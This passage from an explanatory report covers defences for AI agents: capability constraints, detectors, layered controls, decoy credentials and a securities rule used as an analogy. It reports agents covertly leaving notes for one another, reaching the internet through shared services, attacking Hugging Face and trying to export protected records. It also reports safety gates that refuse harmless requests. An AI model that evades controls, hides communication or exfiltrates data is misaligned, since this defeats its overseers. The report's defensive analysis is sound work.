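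CapLite, the paper's own design, takes its rules from the descriptions of the tools. Code then allows a payment or message only if details such as the recipient and amount appear in the user's request. No attack succeeded in 13,935 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the calculation in the section on testing would put the true rate below about 0.02%, but they were not, because each model faced the same 929 combinations of task and attack. The design itself is a better reason for confidence, because it rules such attacks out if the code is correct. It does not restrict the text of a message, so an attacker could still influence what the agent writes to a legitimate recipient.

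These designs can also be slow. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured an average of 165 seconds per task for CaMeL with one model and 105 seconds with another. It reports that such isolation results in 10 to 100 times the delay of an undefended agent.

Papers on newer designs report smaller losses. In *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), an agent whose action is refused receives a list of permitted alternatives, such as asking for authorisation of that one action or reading a suspicious document in a disposable copy of the session. The system completed between 64% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected sessions. These completion rates aren't comparable with the figures from Xu and colleagues, which come from different tests. *Twin Agent* (2026), in which one agent reads untrusted material and passes short hints to another that acts, also reports high completion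 rates on tests including AgentDojo.

These defences also do not always transfer to other kinds of agent. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a design like CaMeL to command-line agents, and neither adaptation clearly reduced successful attacks. The Progent adaptation also cut completed work by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. These results apply to those adaptations, and a better one might do well.

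Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder still to constrain, because they normally decide each click after seeing the last result. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planner write a program in advance with a branch for each situation it could foresee, such as a cookie notice. This kept up to 57% of the performance of strong models. An attacker couldn't add a step, but could disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent would then follow its own plan to the attacker's site. The researchers tried to catch this with a second model that checked the screen, but it had the usual problem of a detector. A narrow check missed other versions of the attack, and a broad one raised too many false positives.

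### The case against relying on constraints

The lost tasks above are false positives, although researchers usually report them as reduced usefulness. Jing's gate cut the attack success rate from 98.3% to 7.7%, but it also refused 11.1% of harmless requests. If it refused ordinary actions at that rate, a task with ten independent actions would have a 69% chance of at least one refusal. People who are refused that often will look for a way to switch the gate off.

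Constraints also cover only what somebody thought of. No rule stopped OpenAI's agents from leaving notes for one another in the package store.

The software that enforces a hard constraint can also have faults. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no direct internet access, but they could reach shared services that did. The block on direct connections worked, but OpenAI concluded that such a block is insufficient when an agent can exploit a shared service with internet access.

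Detectors have versions of all three problems. They also raise false positives, and they measure only the features someone chose. A detector that counted each agent's tool calls would have missed the notes, just as the rules did. Detectors are also software, so they can have faults.

A hard constraint never stops an action that its rules don't cover, while a detector might flag that action as unusual. But a constraint is much easier to test. One attempted order above a spending cap shows whether the cap works on that route, while measuring a detector's miss rate can take hundreds of injected incidents. The tester still has to find all the routes, including other payment methods and logins.

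### Layers that fail separately

OpenAI's technical report concludes that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". It calls for several overlapping, independent controls at each of three stages: preventing an attack, detecting it and limiting the damage.

Whether layers fail independently matters more than how many there are. If three layers fail independently and each fails to stop one attack in ten, one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But if in one attack out of 50 the attacker obtains an administrator's login that switches off all three, at least one attack in 50 gets through, which is 20 times the rate.

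For the purchasing agent, the company could have its bank enforce the cap, run the detector on a separate system, and arrange with suppliers to let it cancel any order within a day. These safeguards would have few points of failure in common. If all three instead relied on one order database that the agent could edit, a single false entry could defeat them all.

OpenAI is rebuilding its research network along these lines. High-risk agents have to run inside virtual machines, with one set of network limits around each sandbox and a separate set around the larger cluster of machines. Further controls are meant to stop an agent from changing its own network limits. Detectors monitor even approved connections for intrusions, data theft and unusual volumes. OpenAI also recommends having AI agents attack these defences continuously, because a seemingly unrelated change can open a gap that was not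 there at the last test.

### How constraints make detection easier

A constraint can make normal behaviour less varied, so that departures stand out. Suppose the purchasing agent occasionally buys furniture, so its daily spending has a standard deviation of $800. A thief who adds $600 a day raises spending by only 0.75 standard deviations. If every order above $500 must go through a manager, the agent's remaining purchases might have a standard deviation of $100, and the same theft would raise spending by six standard deviations.

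Refused attempts are also useful evidence, available before the harm occurs. On the afternoon of 6 July, OpenAI's rebuilt package store rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses, about 35 hours before an agent succeeded. Although there were only three, they deserved more attention than ordinary errors because agents had used the old store to reach the internet. OpenAI doesn't report whether anyone saw them at the time.

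Sophos found that harmless agents also retry blocked tasks, so what an agent tried to reach matters more than how many times it was refused. A single refused attempt to open the payroll file may justify a review.

### Decoy credentials

Operators can also plant decoys, like the fake password described earlier. According to *PHANTOM* (2026), Spitzner defined such "honeytokens" as fake accounts, files, database records and credentials, and Juels and Rivest later applied the idea to stolen password databases. A detector that only checks whether a decoy has been used needs no baseline.

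The chance of catching a thief depends on how many decoys there are. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) considers an attacker who sees *m* real credentials and *k* decoys, can't tell them apart, and picks one at random. If the monitoring misses a used decoy with probability *β*:

P(detect) = *k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*)

With 2 real credentials, 8 decoys and a 5% miss rate, the chance of detecting an attacker who tries one credential at random is 76%. The chance falls towards zero if the attacker can recognise the real ones, for example from the names of the tools that use them.

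Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested decoys against small AI models that were trying to export protected records from a mock service. The service had a debugging page that leaked a real key. In 20 sessions with the leak, the model exported the records every time. It never exported them when Ghifiardi removed the leak or replaced the real key with a decoy. In 19 of the 20 decoy sessions, the model used the decoy and lost its access. The decoy therefore added detection but no measurable prevention beyond that achieved by removing the leak.

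The placement of the decoys also mattered. In an earlier trial, a different model bypassed decoys in other parts of the service and targeted the real key directly. The tests used small models and a single artificial target, and zero exports in 20 sessions is still consistent with a true success rate of up to 16%.

Legitimate agents can touch decoys too. In one case, an agent that already had the correct key read the debugging page, used the decoy it found there instead and was cut off. Harmless agents explore and improvise, so an operator should expect a few false positives and choose a response that is easy to reverse. Ghifiardi's system, for example, blocked the client for 15 minutes.

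Decoys can still be far more precise than a general detector. Suppose that in the fleet of a million sessions a day, 3 of the 10 harmful sessions use a decoy, and so does one harmless session in 200,000. Reviewers then get 3 true alerts and 5 false ones a day, a precision of 38%, compared with 0.9% for the fleet's first detector. The company still needs the detector to catch the other 7 harmful sessions, which don't use a decoy.

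### A regulation that requires limits and review

The SEC's Market Access Rule, 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires US brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one to combine preset limits with monitoring. According to JD Supra, the risk controls have to be automatic and act before the trade.

The controls must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, according to Mondaq, and must be designed to stop erroneous orders. The SEC adds that only authorised people may use the trading systems, and that surveillance staff must receive reports of completed trades immediately. These reports give staff a chance to notice a harmful pattern of trades that are each within the limits.

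The broker must also have direct and exclusive control of the limits, with a few exceptions, so a customer can't raise the limit on its own orders. For the same reason, an agent shouldn't be able to edit its own spending cap. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) requires the broker to review the controls at least once a year and document the review, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

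The rule has not made every broker's limits effective. Knight Capital lost its $460 million 21 months after the SEC adopted the rule. The brokerage industry's own regulator, FINRA, has since found less visible failures. FINRA's *Market Access* describes firms that relied on a vendor's controls without understanding them, and some were unsure what their own limits were. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists firms that lacked adequate procedures to ensure that temporary limit increases were reversed.

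The same mistake would be easy to make with the purchasing agent. Suppose a manager raises its cap from $2,000 to $20,000 an hour for an office move, and nobody lowers it afterwards. The next time the agent starts placing a $50 order every second, the detector will stop it at $15,000, before it reaches the cap.
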